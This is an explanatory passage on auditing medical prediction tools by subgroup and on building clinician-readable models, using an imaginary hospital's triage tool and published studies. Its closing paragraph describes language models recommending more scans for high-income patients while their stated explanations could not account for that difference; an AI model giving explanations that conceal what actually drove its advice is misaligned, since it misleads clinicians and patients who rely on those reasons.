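The hospital sets its limits before anyone sees a result. Sensitivity must be at least 80%, and the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio must be between 0.8 and 1.25. A subgroup passes if the whole 95% confidence interval is within the limit and fails if the whole interval is outside it. Anything else counts as "not enough evidence".

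Without that third verdict, a small group would pass whenever the audit failed to find a problem. *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* recommends the same approach in its example of a tool that reads chest X-rays. If a group has too few cases for a stable estimate, the hospital's committee records a gap in the evidence rather than inferring that the tool is safe.

### The results

The tool runs in the background for a year. Nobody sees its scores, so they can't affect anyone's care.

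| Subgroup | Patients | Serious cases | Flagged | Sensitivity (95% interval) | O:E ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 30,000 | 600 | 558 | 93% (91% to 95%) | 1.0 (0.9 to 1.1) |
| 65 and over | 4,000 | 400 | 300 | 75% (70% to 79%) | 1.5 (1.4 to 1.6) |
| Taking beta-blockers | 2,500 | 150 | 90 | 60% (52% to 68%) | 1.0 (0.9 to 1.2) |
| Needing an interpreter | 1,000 | 40 | 34 | 85% (70% to 94%) | 1.1 (0.8 to 1.5) |
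| Everyone | 37,500 | 1,190 | 982 | 83% (80% to 85%) | 1.1 (1.1 to 1.2) |

The tool passes on both measures for all patients combined and for patients under 65, who make up most of the total. It fails on both for older patients, because it predicted only two thirds of the serious cases that occurred.

For patients on beta-blockers, the tool predicted about the right number of serious cases but assigned high risk to the wrong patients, so it missed 40% of the serious cases. An audit that checked only the ratio of observed to expected cases (O:E) would have passed the tool for this group.

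The tool's sensitivity for patients who need an interpreter is slightly above average. But its interval extends down to 70%, so the verdict is "not enough evidence".

Liu and colleagues recommend two further kinds of test. The first is to review the errors. A doctor and a nurse go through all 208 missed cases and find that 60 of those patients (29%) took beta-blockers, compared with 7% of all patients. The second is to change the inputs. The auditors resubmit those 60 records with a faster pulse, and most of the predicted risks rise above 5%. This supports the nurse's suspicion that the tool relies heavily on the pulse.

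### How many cases are enough?

The usual minimum for an external validation is 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman tested six published models on samples of different sizes and recommended at least 100 patients with the outcome, ideally 200 or more (*Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, 2015). Yet in a review of 78 external validation studies, 46% had fewer than 100 such patients (cited by Riley, Ensor and colleagues in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, 2016).

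The next table gives the 95% intervals for a tool that catches 80% of cases and predicts the total number of cases exactly, assuming the outcome is rare.

| Cases | Interval for sensitivity | Interval for the O:E ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% to 97% | 0.54 to 1.86 |
| 40 | 64% to 91% | 0.73 to 1.36 |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 0.82 to 1.22 |
| 200 | 74% to 85% | 0.87 to 1.15 |
| 400 | 76% to 84% | 0.91 to 1.10 |

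With 100 cases, even a perfect O:E ratio only just passes the hospital's limits of 0.8 and 1.25.

In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) prefer calculating the sample size for each model to using a rule of thumb. Researchers state how narrow they want the confidence interval for each performance measure to be. They then assume an outcome rate, a c-statistic and a spread of predicted risks, usually taken from the derivation study, and calculate the number of patients needed for each measure. The largest number is the minimum sample size.

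One example is the ISARIC 4C model for COVID-19, where 43% of patients had the outcome. Validating it required 347 patients for the c-statistic, 423 for the O:E ratio and 949 for the calibration slope, so meeting all three requirements took 949 patients, including 408 with the outcome. In simulated studies of only 100 patients, the model was perfectly calibrated by design, but the apparent risk among patients with a predicted risk below 5% still ranged from about 0% to 30%.

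The calculation depends on assumptions that may be wrong. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) allows for uncertainty about the model's true performance. For the same COVID-19 model, this raised the required sample size from 1,056 patients to 1,181.

An auditor who wants a verdict on each subgroup needs enough cases in each one. If the tool keeps catching 85% of serious cases among patients who need an interpreter, the hospital will need about 260 such cases before the lower end of the confidence interval rises above 80%. At 40 cases a year, that takes six and a half years, and the vendor will have replaced the tool long before then. Pooling data with other hospitals is faster, provided they use the same version and define a serious case the same way.

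### Intersections run out of data

A tool can do well for women and for older patients but badly for older women, so auditors also want to look at combinations of groups. Two sexes, four age bands, five ethnic groups and three kinds of insurance make 120 combinations. Even if the imaginary hospital's 1,190 serious cases were spread evenly, each combination would have only about ten.

Real data look much the same. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) examined predictions of death in MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records, for 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance. The median combination had 45.5 patients and five deaths. Sensitivity ranged from 33% to 100%, but in a group with five deaths, one more missed death lowers sensitivity by 20 percentage points. Some of the larger combinations differed from the overall figures too, so the variation isn't all noise.

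In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) calculated which of 156 subgroups of intensive care patients had enough data to detect a meaningful difference. Of the subgroups defined by one characteristic, 75% had enough, compared with 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three.

The usual formulas can also fail for very small groups. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for this kind of analysis, uses a different method to calculate the c-statistic's interval when a group has 50 patients or fewer, because the standard method gives misleading intervals for groups that small.

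### False alarms from many comparisons

Auditing four subgroups on two measures requires eight comparisons. If each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. With 20 subgroups, it is 87%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With eight comparisons, each interval has to be at the 99.4% level. The interval for sensitivity in the older patients then runs from 69% to 81%, so their sensitivity no longer clearly fails, though their O:E ratio still fails.

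Other methods miss fewer real differences. Roy and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences an audit reports. Adu Bonsu used the Romano–Wolf procedure, which redraws the patients at random many times to see how large the differences get by chance. This accounts for overlap between subgroups, whose results tend to rise and fall together because one patient, such as an 80-year-old man with heart disease, can count in several of them.

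Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real faults harder to detect, and a missed fault does more harm here than an unneeded extra check. Liu and colleagues say that subgroup results should be used to find groups that may be at risk, not to test hypotheses, and that a larger sample should then confirm the findings. By that standard, a hospital needs no correction to decide which patients get an extra check, but it should use one before announcing that the tool is biased against a subgroup.

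### Pooling estimates across subgroups

Statisticians can steady an estimate from a small group by pulling it towards the average of all groups, which they call shrinkage. *MESD* (2026) gives a simple formula, with n as the size of the group:

pooled estimate = w × group's own estimate + (1 − w) × overall average, where w = n / (n + λ)

A larger λ means a stronger pull. If n is the number of serious cases and λ is 100, the patients who need an interpreter get a weight of 40/140, or 0.29, and their estimated sensitivity falls from 85% to 83%.

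Pooling is risky because the group may really be different. If the tool had caught only 24 of the 40 cases (60%), the pooled estimate would have been 76%, and a bad result would have looked only slightly too low. Ideally, λ is estimated from the data. If the large groups differ a lot from each other, the pull on the small ones should be weak. In this hospital, the large groups' rates range from 60% to 93%, so a λ of 100 is far too high.

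Most of the evidence for shrinkage comes from problems other than subgroup audits. *MESD* applies it to the stability of a model's explanations. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) covers drug trials, and cites evidence from pairs of identical trials that shrinkage can predict subgroup results better than the standard methods. This is a good reason to report a pooled estimate next to the raw one, but a subgroup shouldn't pass an audit on the strength of data from patients outside it.

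### Subgroups that nobody listed

Staff can only list the groups they think of. Liu and colleagues describe an audit of an AI system for hip fractures (not the one that relied on the scanner) that had an error rate of 2.5%. When the auditors read through the errors, they noticed many patients with abnormal bones or joints, for example from Paget's disease. They then labelled every such patient in the data and found that the system was wrong about half of them.

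An algorithm can do some of this searching. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognize an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the images into 15 groups by similarity. The model's sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across these groups, compared with 39% to 60% across the listed groups, such as men, Black patients or patients with a collapsed lung.

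Part of that wide range comes from the method. The algorithm sorted the images partly by the model's own predictions, and sensitivity will always be high in a group of images that the model flagged. In the group with 98% sensitivity, specificity was 2%, so the model had flagged nearly every image.

Other differences are harder to dismiss. Two groups looked alike in the records, with many tubes and other devices visible in both groups' X-rays, but the model caught 39% of enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. Bissoto and colleagues could not say why. Overall, the groups differed far more in how the X-rays were taken than in age, sex or ethnicity, so an audit by demographic group alone would have missed much of the variation.

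Experts can use an unnamed cluster to decide where to look, but staff can't restrict a tool for patients they can't recognize. The hospital also needs data from new patients to confirm any difference the algorithm finds, because the algorithm was searching for differences.

### Why fairness measures conflict

The hospital set the same minimum for every group. No tool can equalize every measure of performance when one group is sicker than another, though some people would go beyond a minimum and require equal results.

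Suppose a tool catches 80% of ill patients in each of two groups, and 60% of the patients it flags in each group are ill (its positive predictive value). In one group 10% of patients are ill, and in the other 30% are.

| | 10% ill | 30% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill | 100 | 300 |
| Ill and flagged | 80 | 240 |
| All flagged | 133 | 400 |
| Flagged but not ill | 53 | 160 |
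| Share of those not ill who get flagged | 53 of 900, or 6% | 160 of 700, or 23% |

The last row is the false positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity. With p as the share of patients who are ill, it has to equal

sensitivity × (1 − positive predictive value) / positive predictive value × p / (1 − p)

Once the first two measures are equal, the false positive rates must differ wherever p differs, unless the tool raises no false alarms. If the hospital instead held sensitivity at 80% and the false positive rate at 6% in both groups, a flagged patient would have a 60% chance of being ill in one group and an 85% chance in the other. Healthy patients in the sicker group can fairly complain about the first arrangement, since they are falsely flagged more often. Under the second, flagged patients in the healthier group can complain that their flags are less reliable.

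*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will usually perform differently in different groups. Which measures are equal depends on why the groups differ. If the same findings carry the same risk in both groups, but one has more patients with worrying findings, the best model is well calibrated in both but has unequal sensitivities, as with the family doctor's patients with sore wrists. If the illness looks the same in both groups but is more common in one, a model that ignores group membership has equal sensitivities but underestimates risk in the group with more illness.

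A gap in sensitivity therefore doesn't prove that a tool was badly made. Pfohl and colleagues suggest weighting the patients so that the groups have a similar mix of findings before comparing them. They also warn that if the data systematically leave out some patients, neither the weighted nor the unweighted comparison is reliable unless the auditor knows how those patients came to be left out.

Requiring the same minimum performance for every subgroup has one practical advantage over requiring equal performance, because a vendor can meet an equality requirement by making the tool worse for the group it serves best, without improving it for anyone else.

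### Multicalibration

Calibration in each listed group still allows errors in smaller groups within them. Multicalibration is a stricter standard. It takes a long list of groups, which may overlap, and requires that for every group and every level of predicted risk v,

|average of (outcome − v)| ≤ α

where the outcome is 1 or 0 and α is a small margin, such as 0.02. In the earlier example of 200 children who all had a predicted risk of 10%, the model is calibrated overall but misses this standard by five percentage points for both infants and older children.

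A simple procedure repairs this kind of error in any model:

1. Sort each group's patients into bands of predicted risk.
2. Find a band where the average predicted risk is off by more than α.
3. Shift the predictions in that band by the size of the error.
4. Repeat until no band in any group is off by more than α.

The procedure must end, because each shift lowers the average squared error by at least α² times the share of patients in the band.

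Sample size is again the obstacle. Splitting the 40 serious cases among patients who need an interpreter across ten bands leaves an average of four per band, and a correction based on four cases is mostly noise. The hospital also has to know each patient's groups when it uses the tool, so group membership becomes an input, which raises objections in the case of ethnicity. A multicalibrated tool can still have very different false positive rates across groups.

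### When a clean result misleads

Roy and colleagues built KAISEN to find out when an audit goes wrong. They generated artificial records for 12,000 patients with each of 16 diseases and put known faults into the records. Their main measure was the largest gap between any two groups in either sensitivity or false positive rate.

Small groups produced clean results that meant very little. The smallest gap an audit will detect four times in five is roughly

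2.8 × √(2s(1 − s) / n)

where s is the assumed sensitivity and n is the number of ill patients in the smallest group. Between age groups, the average gap was 11 points and never reached statistical significance in any of the 16 diseases. But the smallest age group had only about 30 ill patients, so the audit could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more. In the imaginary hospital, a comparison of two groups with 40 serious cases each and a sensitivity of around 80% could detect a gap of 25 points. Roy and colleagues recommend printing this figure next to every result, which costs nothing.

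The paper's text says that detecting a five-point gap with 80% power takes about 8,000 patients per group, but its table gives 73% power at that size. The table suggests that 80% power would take about 10,000 patients per group.

They also tested a method for finding out why groups differ. It changes the inputs that may be proxies for social disadvantage and measures how much the predictions change. With the right inputs, it identified the cause correctly in all 144 runs. They then used unrelated inputs in 48 runs where the model was at fault. The method detected no problem in 36 of them and attributed the problem to the outcome data in the other 12. The imaginary hospital's auditors could have made the same mistake if they had changed the temperature on those 60 records but not the pulse, because the predicted risks might have barely changed.

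Repairs didn't always fix the intended fault. Recalibrating each group separately improved calibration in 33 of 48 runs but narrowed the gap in error rates in only 19. Setting a separate threshold for each group narrowed the gap in all 48.

KAISEN's alarm for faults that develop later caught 40 of the 48, after an average of about 3,000 patients. All 27 of its false alarms came from one of the three sets of simulated patients, so an alarm level that suits one hospital may be wrong for another.

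All these percentages depend on how Roy and colleagues generated their patients, and real patients would give different figures. But the formula for the smallest detectable gap is standard statistics and applies to any audit.

### When equally good models disagree

Two models can have the same overall c-statistic and still predict very different risks for the same patient. If these differences are concentrated in one subgroup, the hospital's choice of model determines how well that subgroup does, and the overall c-statistics provide no basis for choosing.

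Adu Bonsu proposes ranking subgroups by this disagreement. D is the difference between two models' c-statistics in the subgroup, divided by 0.30, and M rises with the subgroup's death rate π as 1 − exp(−3π). The index is

V = 0.25 D + 0.25 M + 0.5 D × M

It is highest where the models disagree and many patients die. The study compared a random forest with logistic regression for predicting death in intensive care, using two databases with about 253,000 admissions in total.

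Of 158 subgroups, nine had a difference clearly above the minimum that Adu Bonsu set in advance. Eight of the nine involved heart patients. Only the broadest subgroup, which included all 3,386 patients with a cardiac diagnosis, had enough data to support the finding. None met the full definition of high priority.

But the two models were not equally good. The plan allowed their overall c-statistics to differ by 0.02, and they differed by 0.049 (0.802 for the random forest and 0.753 for logistic regression). Adu Bonsu therefore treats the results as a disagreement between two particular models, not as evidence about equally good models in general. Some of the disagreement may have arisen only because logistic regression was the weaker model. A third model in the study, gradient-boosted trees, scored 0.791 and would have been a fairer comparison for the random forest.

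The ranking was also unstable. The order of the subgroups on one part of the data had almost no correlation (0.03) with the size of the models' disagreements on another. In simulations with 25 patients and no real difference, the method still reported one 61% of the time. For now, the index is a way to list groups to investigate.

A hospital could use a simpler version of this idea by running two tools on the same patients and counting how often only one of them flags a patient. Each time, exactly one tool is wrong. The hospital can count these disagreements without knowing the patients' outcomes, so it can use all 1,000 patients who need an interpreter, not only the 40 serious cases. The count misses mistakes that both tools make.

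### Deciding for each subgroup

In the last step, reflection, the hospital decides how to act on its verdicts. Liu and colleagues write that, without the developer's help, a user can add human oversight, limit the tool to certain patients, or withdraw it.

| Subgroup | Verdict | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | Pass | Use |
| 65 and over | Fail, with risks too low | Recalibrate, then use |
| Taking beta-blockers | Fail, with risks given to the wrong patients | Withhold |
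| Needing an interpreter | Not enough evidence | Restrict |

For older patients, the hospital recalibrates the tool on a random half of the data. An older patient whose estimated risk used to be about 3.3% now reaches the 5% threshold. Because better calibration doesn't guarantee fewer missed cases, the hospital tests sensitivity again on the other half. The tool catches 176 of 200 serious cases, or 88%, with an interval from 83% to 92%, so it passes. More older patients who aren't seriously ill will now go to the front of the queue, and the department needs enough doctors to see them.

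Recalibration wouldn't help patients on beta-blockers, whose total was already right. Withholding the tool returns them to ordinary nurse triage, which helps only if nurses do better. Liu and colleagues point out that hospitals seldom measure this. In this case, during the year the tool ran in the background, nurses sent 114 of the 150 serious cases (76%) straight to a doctor, compared with 60% for the tool.

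For patients who need an interpreter, the hospital may use the tool to move someone up the queue but not to leave anyone waiting. A nurse, with an interpreter, assesses every patient the tool doesn't flag. That is fewer than three patients a day, a small amount of extra work to avoid relying on only 40 cases. Liu and colleagues warn that such restrictions can create a two-tier service, so the hospital sets a date to review this one and asks two neighbouring hospitals to share their cases.

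It also agrees in advance on what Liu and colleagues call a hard stop. If the interval for the past year's sensitivity falls entirely below 80% in any group that uses the tool, staff switch it off for that group the same day. If the vendor changes the model, the new version runs in the background until it has passed the same tests.

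## Can an AI system's decision logic be written so that a clinician can check it?

The imaginary hospital's audit compared a tool's predictions with patients' outcomes. A model can pass every such comparison and still be dangerous. The best-known example dates from the mid-1990s, when researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die.

### The asthma error

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a plan for hospitals to admit patients with a high predicted risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, their c-statistic was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

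The researchers were also testing a program that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules, and one rule gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than the others. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have denied them the care that lowered their risk.

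Accuracy figures would not have revealed this. Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they go straight to intensive care, and 20% would die at home. A model that gives them a risk of 5% is perfectly calibrated at the hospital that supplied the data and at any other with the same practice. External validation there would confirm the calibration, as would an audit with asthma as a subgroup. The error would show up only after a hospital had used the model to send people home. Correcting it beforehand would lower the model's measured accuracy, because the asthma patients in the test data also had intensive care.

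The team assumed that the neural networks had learned that asthma lowered the risk, and it knew several ways to remove that pattern. It rejected the networks anyway because nobody could tell what else they had learned. For example, pregnant women might also get especially intensive treatment, which might lead a network to rate pregnancy as protective. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the error was in a single weight that anyone could see and change.

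Lasko and colleagues instead blame the choice of what to predict. The models estimated how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care, while doctors wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive at home. If they are right, a different algorithm would not have corrected the mistake. The original researchers had said they were assuming the two probabilities would be similar for low-risk patients. Lasko and colleagues also credit the readable model with showing for which patients that assumption failed.

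Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, 11% of whom had died. They used a generalized additive model, which gives each finding its own curve and adds up the results:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for a few pairs of findings

A doctor can look at each curve separately. The baseline is about −2.2, a risk of 10%. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5 °C adds about 1. If everything else about the patient is average, the total is −0.85, a risk of 30%.

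This model also rated asthma as protective. Its curves showed the same suspicious effect for two factors that the 1990s project had missed, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The reason may be that these patients also get earlier and more aggressive care. The heart rate curve revealed a gap in the data. For 91% of patients, heart rate was recorded as 0, meaning normal or not measured, and nobody had a value between 40 and 120. If a hospital entered a real pulse of 80, the model would have no data for estimating its effect on risk. A test on held-back patients would not reveal this, because their records have the same gap.

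Doctors can repair such a model by deleting or redrawing a curve. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes software for this and uses the pneumonia model as an example. Deleting the asthma term gives patients with asthma an average risk. This is a cautious edit, since their risk without intensive care is probably above average. The data include few patients with asthma who went without that care, so how far above average their risk should be set is a matter of judgment.

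### Scores and rule lists

The most direct way to get logic a clinician can check is to derive a model short enough to read. Many medical scores are that short, but people often set their points by hand. A panel of experts did so for CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or over, and two for an earlier stroke or a brief blockage that resembles one. A total of 0 means a risk of 1.9%, and 6 means 18.2%.

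Other developers fit a logistic regression and round the weights. Rounding can make the score worse because it treats each weight separately. The four weights in the nausea score range from 0.65 to 1.27, and all round to 1.

Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, search for the best whole-number points directly, with a method called RiskSLIM. It looks for the score that minimizes

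average of log(1 + exp(−y × score)) + C × number of findings used

where y is 1 for patients with the outcome and −1 for the others. The score is on the log-odds scale and includes a constant. The first part is what ordinary logistic regression minimizes. It penalizes confident mistakes most: a patient with a predicted risk of 90% who stays well adds 2.3 to the total before averaging, and one with a predicted risk of 60% adds 0.9. The second part keeps the score short. If C is 0.01, a finding has to lower the average penalty by more than 0.01 to earn its place.

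The points must also be whole numbers within a range such as −5 to 5. With 30 candidate findings, that leaves about 10³¹ possible scores, too many to try individually. The algorithm instead calculates the lowest penalty that any score in a large batch could have. If that is higher than the penalty of the best score found so far, it discards the batch. It stops when no remaining score could be better.

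The search can therefore end with a proof that no other score of the permitted form fits the derivation data better. If the best five-item score still performs badly, the developers know that five items are too few and that a better search would not have helped. But the proof covers only the derivation patients, so the score still needs external validation.

Ustun and Rudin report that RiskSLIM consistently matched or beat the usual rounding methods on six public datasets. One dataset concerned breast cancer, but others concerned spam and poisonous mushrooms, so there is less evidence for medicine than the number of datasets suggests.

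Even a short score can depend on findings that few doctors can check. The 2HELPS2B score, described in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, estimates the risk of seizures from the patient's history of seizures and five patterns in a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The points are easy to add up once someone has recognized the patterns.

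A rule list is a series of if-then statements that requires no arithmetic. The first statement that fits the patient determines the result. The ankle rule of 1992 has this form. An algorithm called CORELS finds the best-fitting rule list and provides a proof that it is the best.

### Letting a language model write the rules

Scores and rule lists learn only from the derivation data. A language model can also contribute what it has picked up from medical texts. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, use one to write a decision rule as a short computer program:

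1. Ordinary software summarizes each finding in the derivation data and how strongly it is associated with the outcome.
2. The language model sees only the names of the findings and a description of the task. For each finding, it suggests a threshold, a medical reason and a level of confidence.
3. The language model combines both sources into a first program, made of if-then statements or points.
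4. The software runs the program on the derivation patients. It shows the language model a sample of the errors, including any patients whom the previous version got right, and the language model makes a small change.
5. Step 4 repeats up to a set limit. The software then picks the version that did best on a second group of patients and tests it once on a third.

The finished program makes predictions without the language model. It gives the same answer for the same patient every time, and a clinician can read every line. In one run, the first version caught about 95% of patients with the outcome but cleared only 15% of those without it. The software selected the tenth version, which was better balanced, and the file kept the other nine with the reason for each change.

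Xu and colleagues tested the method by predicting depression from substances in the blood and by classifying patients in a private set of critical care records. The table gives the share of critical care patients whom each method classified correctly. XGBoost is an opaque model that combines many decision trees. The explainable boosting machine is a newer model related to the curve-based pneumonia model.

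| Derivation patients | Medical Heuristic Learning | CORELS rule list | Explainable boosting machine | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70.0% | 70.8% | 74.1% | 69.7% |
| 500 | 60.8% | 71.2% | 75.6% | 74.6% |
| 1,000 | 70.8% | 71.2% | 76.5% | 76.9% |
| 3,000 | 70.5% | 71.3% | 73.9% | 75.2% |

The new method did best with almost no data. With ten derivation patients, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 58% for the boosting machine and 52% for XGBoost. That makes sense, because an algorithm can learn very little from ten patients, while the language model starts with some medical knowledge. With 100 or more patients, the plain rule list was just as readable and more accurate, sometimes slightly and sometimes clearly.

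Xu and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion, mainly because they compare methods by F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV / (sensitivity + PPV)

Half of the test patients had the outcome, so a rule that flagged everyone would have a sensitivity of 100%, a PPV of 50% and an F1 of 0.667. On depression, the new method's F1 ranged from 0.587 to 0.623, so that rule would have beaten it and most of its competitors. This reflects the limitations of F1 more than the quality of the methods.

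The method also performed better when nearly all the derivation patients were ill or nearly all were well. At those extremes, most of the other methods put almost everyone in the larger group. But Xu and colleagues kept their threshold at 50%, and a developer would normally move it when an outcome is rare. When 50 of every 51 derivation patients were ill, CORELS declared everyone well. That can't be the best-fitting list, so the result looks like a fault in the set-up.

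The choice of language model changes the rule. Xu and colleagues tried seven configurations on the same data. On depression, GPT-5.5's programs caught 90% of the patients with the condition but also flagged 81% of those without it, while programs from other configurations were more balanced. A hospital could compare language models as a stability check, like the one Kornblith and colleagues ran on the abdominal rule, and be wary of any finding that appears in only one model's programs.

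A readable program also makes changes visible. In another test, Xu and colleagues replaced one set of sepsis criteria in the records with another and gave the language model only 40 new patients. The model revised its old program line by line. The revised version caught more cases than one written from scratch (89% against 81%) but cleared fewer of the other patients (29% against 37%), so its accuracy was about the same. Nobody has validated these programs at another hospital, so, like the G-FIGS rules, they remain at the first level of evidence.

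### Keeping a validated rule

Medicine already has rules with good evidence behind them, and doctors often forget them or apply them wrongly. Xiang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *CDR-Agent*, leave such rules unchanged and use AI to apply them. Their system has 15 published rules for injuries, each typed out as a small program, and it works in three steps:

1. It measures how similar the doctor's note is in meaning to a description of each rule, and selects any rule whose similarity stands out from the rest.
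2. A language model reads the note and fills in the findings that the rule needs. The system drops rules that don't apply, such as a children's rule for an adult.
3. The rule's program runs on those findings and gives its advice.

A clinician can't follow the arithmetic of the first step, but can see which rule the system picked and which findings it filled in.

Xiang and colleagues tested it on 400 artificial notes they generated from PECARN records and on 144 notes from public collections, most of them about real patients. For comparison, they gave the same language model, GPT-4o, each note with all the rules at once and asked for the result.

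| | Artificial notes: CDR-Agent | Artificial notes: GPT-4o alone | Public notes: CDR-Agent | Public notes: GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked exactly the right rules | 98% | 42% | 51% | 43% |
| Sensitivity | 98% | 82% | 68% | 94% |
| Specificity | 69% | 71% | 98% | 65% |

The artificial notes were easy because each contained every finding and called for just one rule. On the public notes, the system picked the wrong set of rules about half the time. The clinicians who labelled those notes disagreed with each other in about a fifth of cases, and Xiang and colleagues counted the system's choice as right if it matched any one clinician's label.

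The public notes didn't record who was injured, so the outcome was GPT-4o's guess, from each note, about whether the patient had had a scan. The sensitivity of 68% therefore doesn't mean that the system missed a third of the injuries. Still, it is worrying that sensitivity dropped because the system treated a finding as absent whenever the note didn't mention it.

The NEXUS rule for neck injuries recommends a scan for anyone with at least one of five findings: tenderness along the middle of the neck, a neurological deficit, reduced alertness, intoxication, or another injury painful enough to distract from the neck. If a note records that the patient is sober and alert and has no tenderness, but doesn't mention neurological deficits or other injuries, the system would clear the neck with two of the five findings unknown.

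A simple remedy, in principle, is to treat each finding as present, absent or unknown. If any of the five findings is present, the patient needs a scan regardless of the others. If all five are absent, the rule clears the patient. Otherwise, the system should ask the doctor about the unknown findings. Xiang and colleagues suggest doing this in practice but left it out of their automated test.

In *Evaluating human–large language model interaction in clinical prediction rule calculation*, Narang, Devisetti and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model can fill in the findings from the notes of 750 children's emergency visits. The team, which includes Kuppermann and Holmes from the original PECARN studies, used 300 visits to develop its instructions to the model and the other 450 to compare the model with expert reviewers.

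| Rule | Children put in the right risk category | 95% interval | Shown to be non-inferior to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head injury, under two | 91% | 85% to 96% | No |
| Head injury, older children | 97% | 94% to 100% | Yes |
| Neck injury | 95% | 91% to 98% | Yes |
| Abdominal injury | 98% | 97% to 100% | Yes |

"Non-inferior" means that the model was unlikely to be more than 7.5 percentage points worse than the experts in both accuracy and sensitivity. The study didn't establish this for children under two. The wide interval suggests that this group included only about a hundred children, so the result doesn't prove that the model was worse. But the evidence is again weakest for the youngest group. The infants' rule may also be harder to apply from notes, since it depends on whether the parent says the child is acting normally, which doctors can write down in many ways.

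The model also identified 34 errors by the experts while the team was settling the correct answers, and correcting those errors changed the risk category of 11 children. It cut the material that physicians had to review in full by 72%. Using the model to help settle the correct answers may have biased the comparison slightly in its favour.

These percentages measure how well the model read the notes, not how many injuries it would catch. A rule filled in by a model is a new system, with errors from both. If the rule flags 99% of injured children, and the model misses the decisive finding in 5% of those, the two together flag about 94%. In the validation by Holmes and colleagues, doctors recorded the findings themselves, so it didn't test the rule with a model filling it in.

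### How much accuracy does readability cost?

The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. The table compares the best opaque model with the best readable ones on four tasks. The first two rows give c-statistics from Caruana and colleagues. The other two give results from Xu and colleagues, as the share of patients classified correctly by models derived from 3,000 patients.

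| Task | Best opaque model | Best weighted sum or set of curves | Rule list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | about 0.86 | 0.86 | |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.78 | 0.78 | |
| Critical care | 75.2% | 75.8% | 71.3% |
| Depression, from blood tests | 68.8% | 65.2% | 59.8% |

Restricting models to adding up weights or curves did not reduce performance on three of the four tasks. On the critical care records, plain logistic regression did as well as any model. The drop in performance on the depression task is probably real, perhaps because the substances in the blood matter in combinations that separate curves can't represent. Rule lists had a larger drop, as expected from a model of a few lines.

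All four tasks use records with a fixed list of findings. This approach doesn't help with an X-ray, because a doctor could learn nothing from a separate curve for each pixel. It is also limited by the size of the model. The hospital readmission model started from 3,956 pieces of information per patient and had more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues showed only the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients. A doctor can check one prediction this way, but an error like the one about asthma could go unnoticed among the remaining terms for years.

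### Explanations that don't match the model

Developers can also keep an opaque model and fit an explanation to each prediction afterwards. LIME, a common tool, makes many slightly altered copies of a patient's record, measures how the prediction changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP divides the prediction among the patient's findings according to how much each one adds, on average, when combined with the others. Xu and colleagues warn that both tools are sensitive to choices unrelated to the patient.

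Suppose a model gives a risk of 25% to patients with both a fast pulse and low blood pressure, and 5% to everyone else. If SHAP compares a patient who has both with someone who has neither, it attributes 10 of the extra 20 percentage points to each finding. If it compares the same patient with someone who has a fast pulse, as many people in intensive care do, but not low blood pressure, it attributes all 20 points to low blood pressure and none to the pulse. Both calculations are correct and the model is the same, but a doctor who saw only the second explanation might conclude that the model doesn't use the pulse.

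Tools like SHAP can still raise useful suspicions. SHAP might well have shown that asthma lowered the risk predicted by the neural networks of the 1990s. But failing to find such a fault with SHAP is much weaker evidence that a model has none.

A language model's explanation of its answer reads like a colleague's reasoning, but the model generates it in the same way as the answer, and nothing guarantees that the answer follows from it. In the experiment by Omar, Soffer and colleagues, models recommended more scans for patients described as having a high income, although the clinical details were identical. If a model cited only those details to justify its advice for both a richer and a poorer patient, its explanations could not account for the difference.

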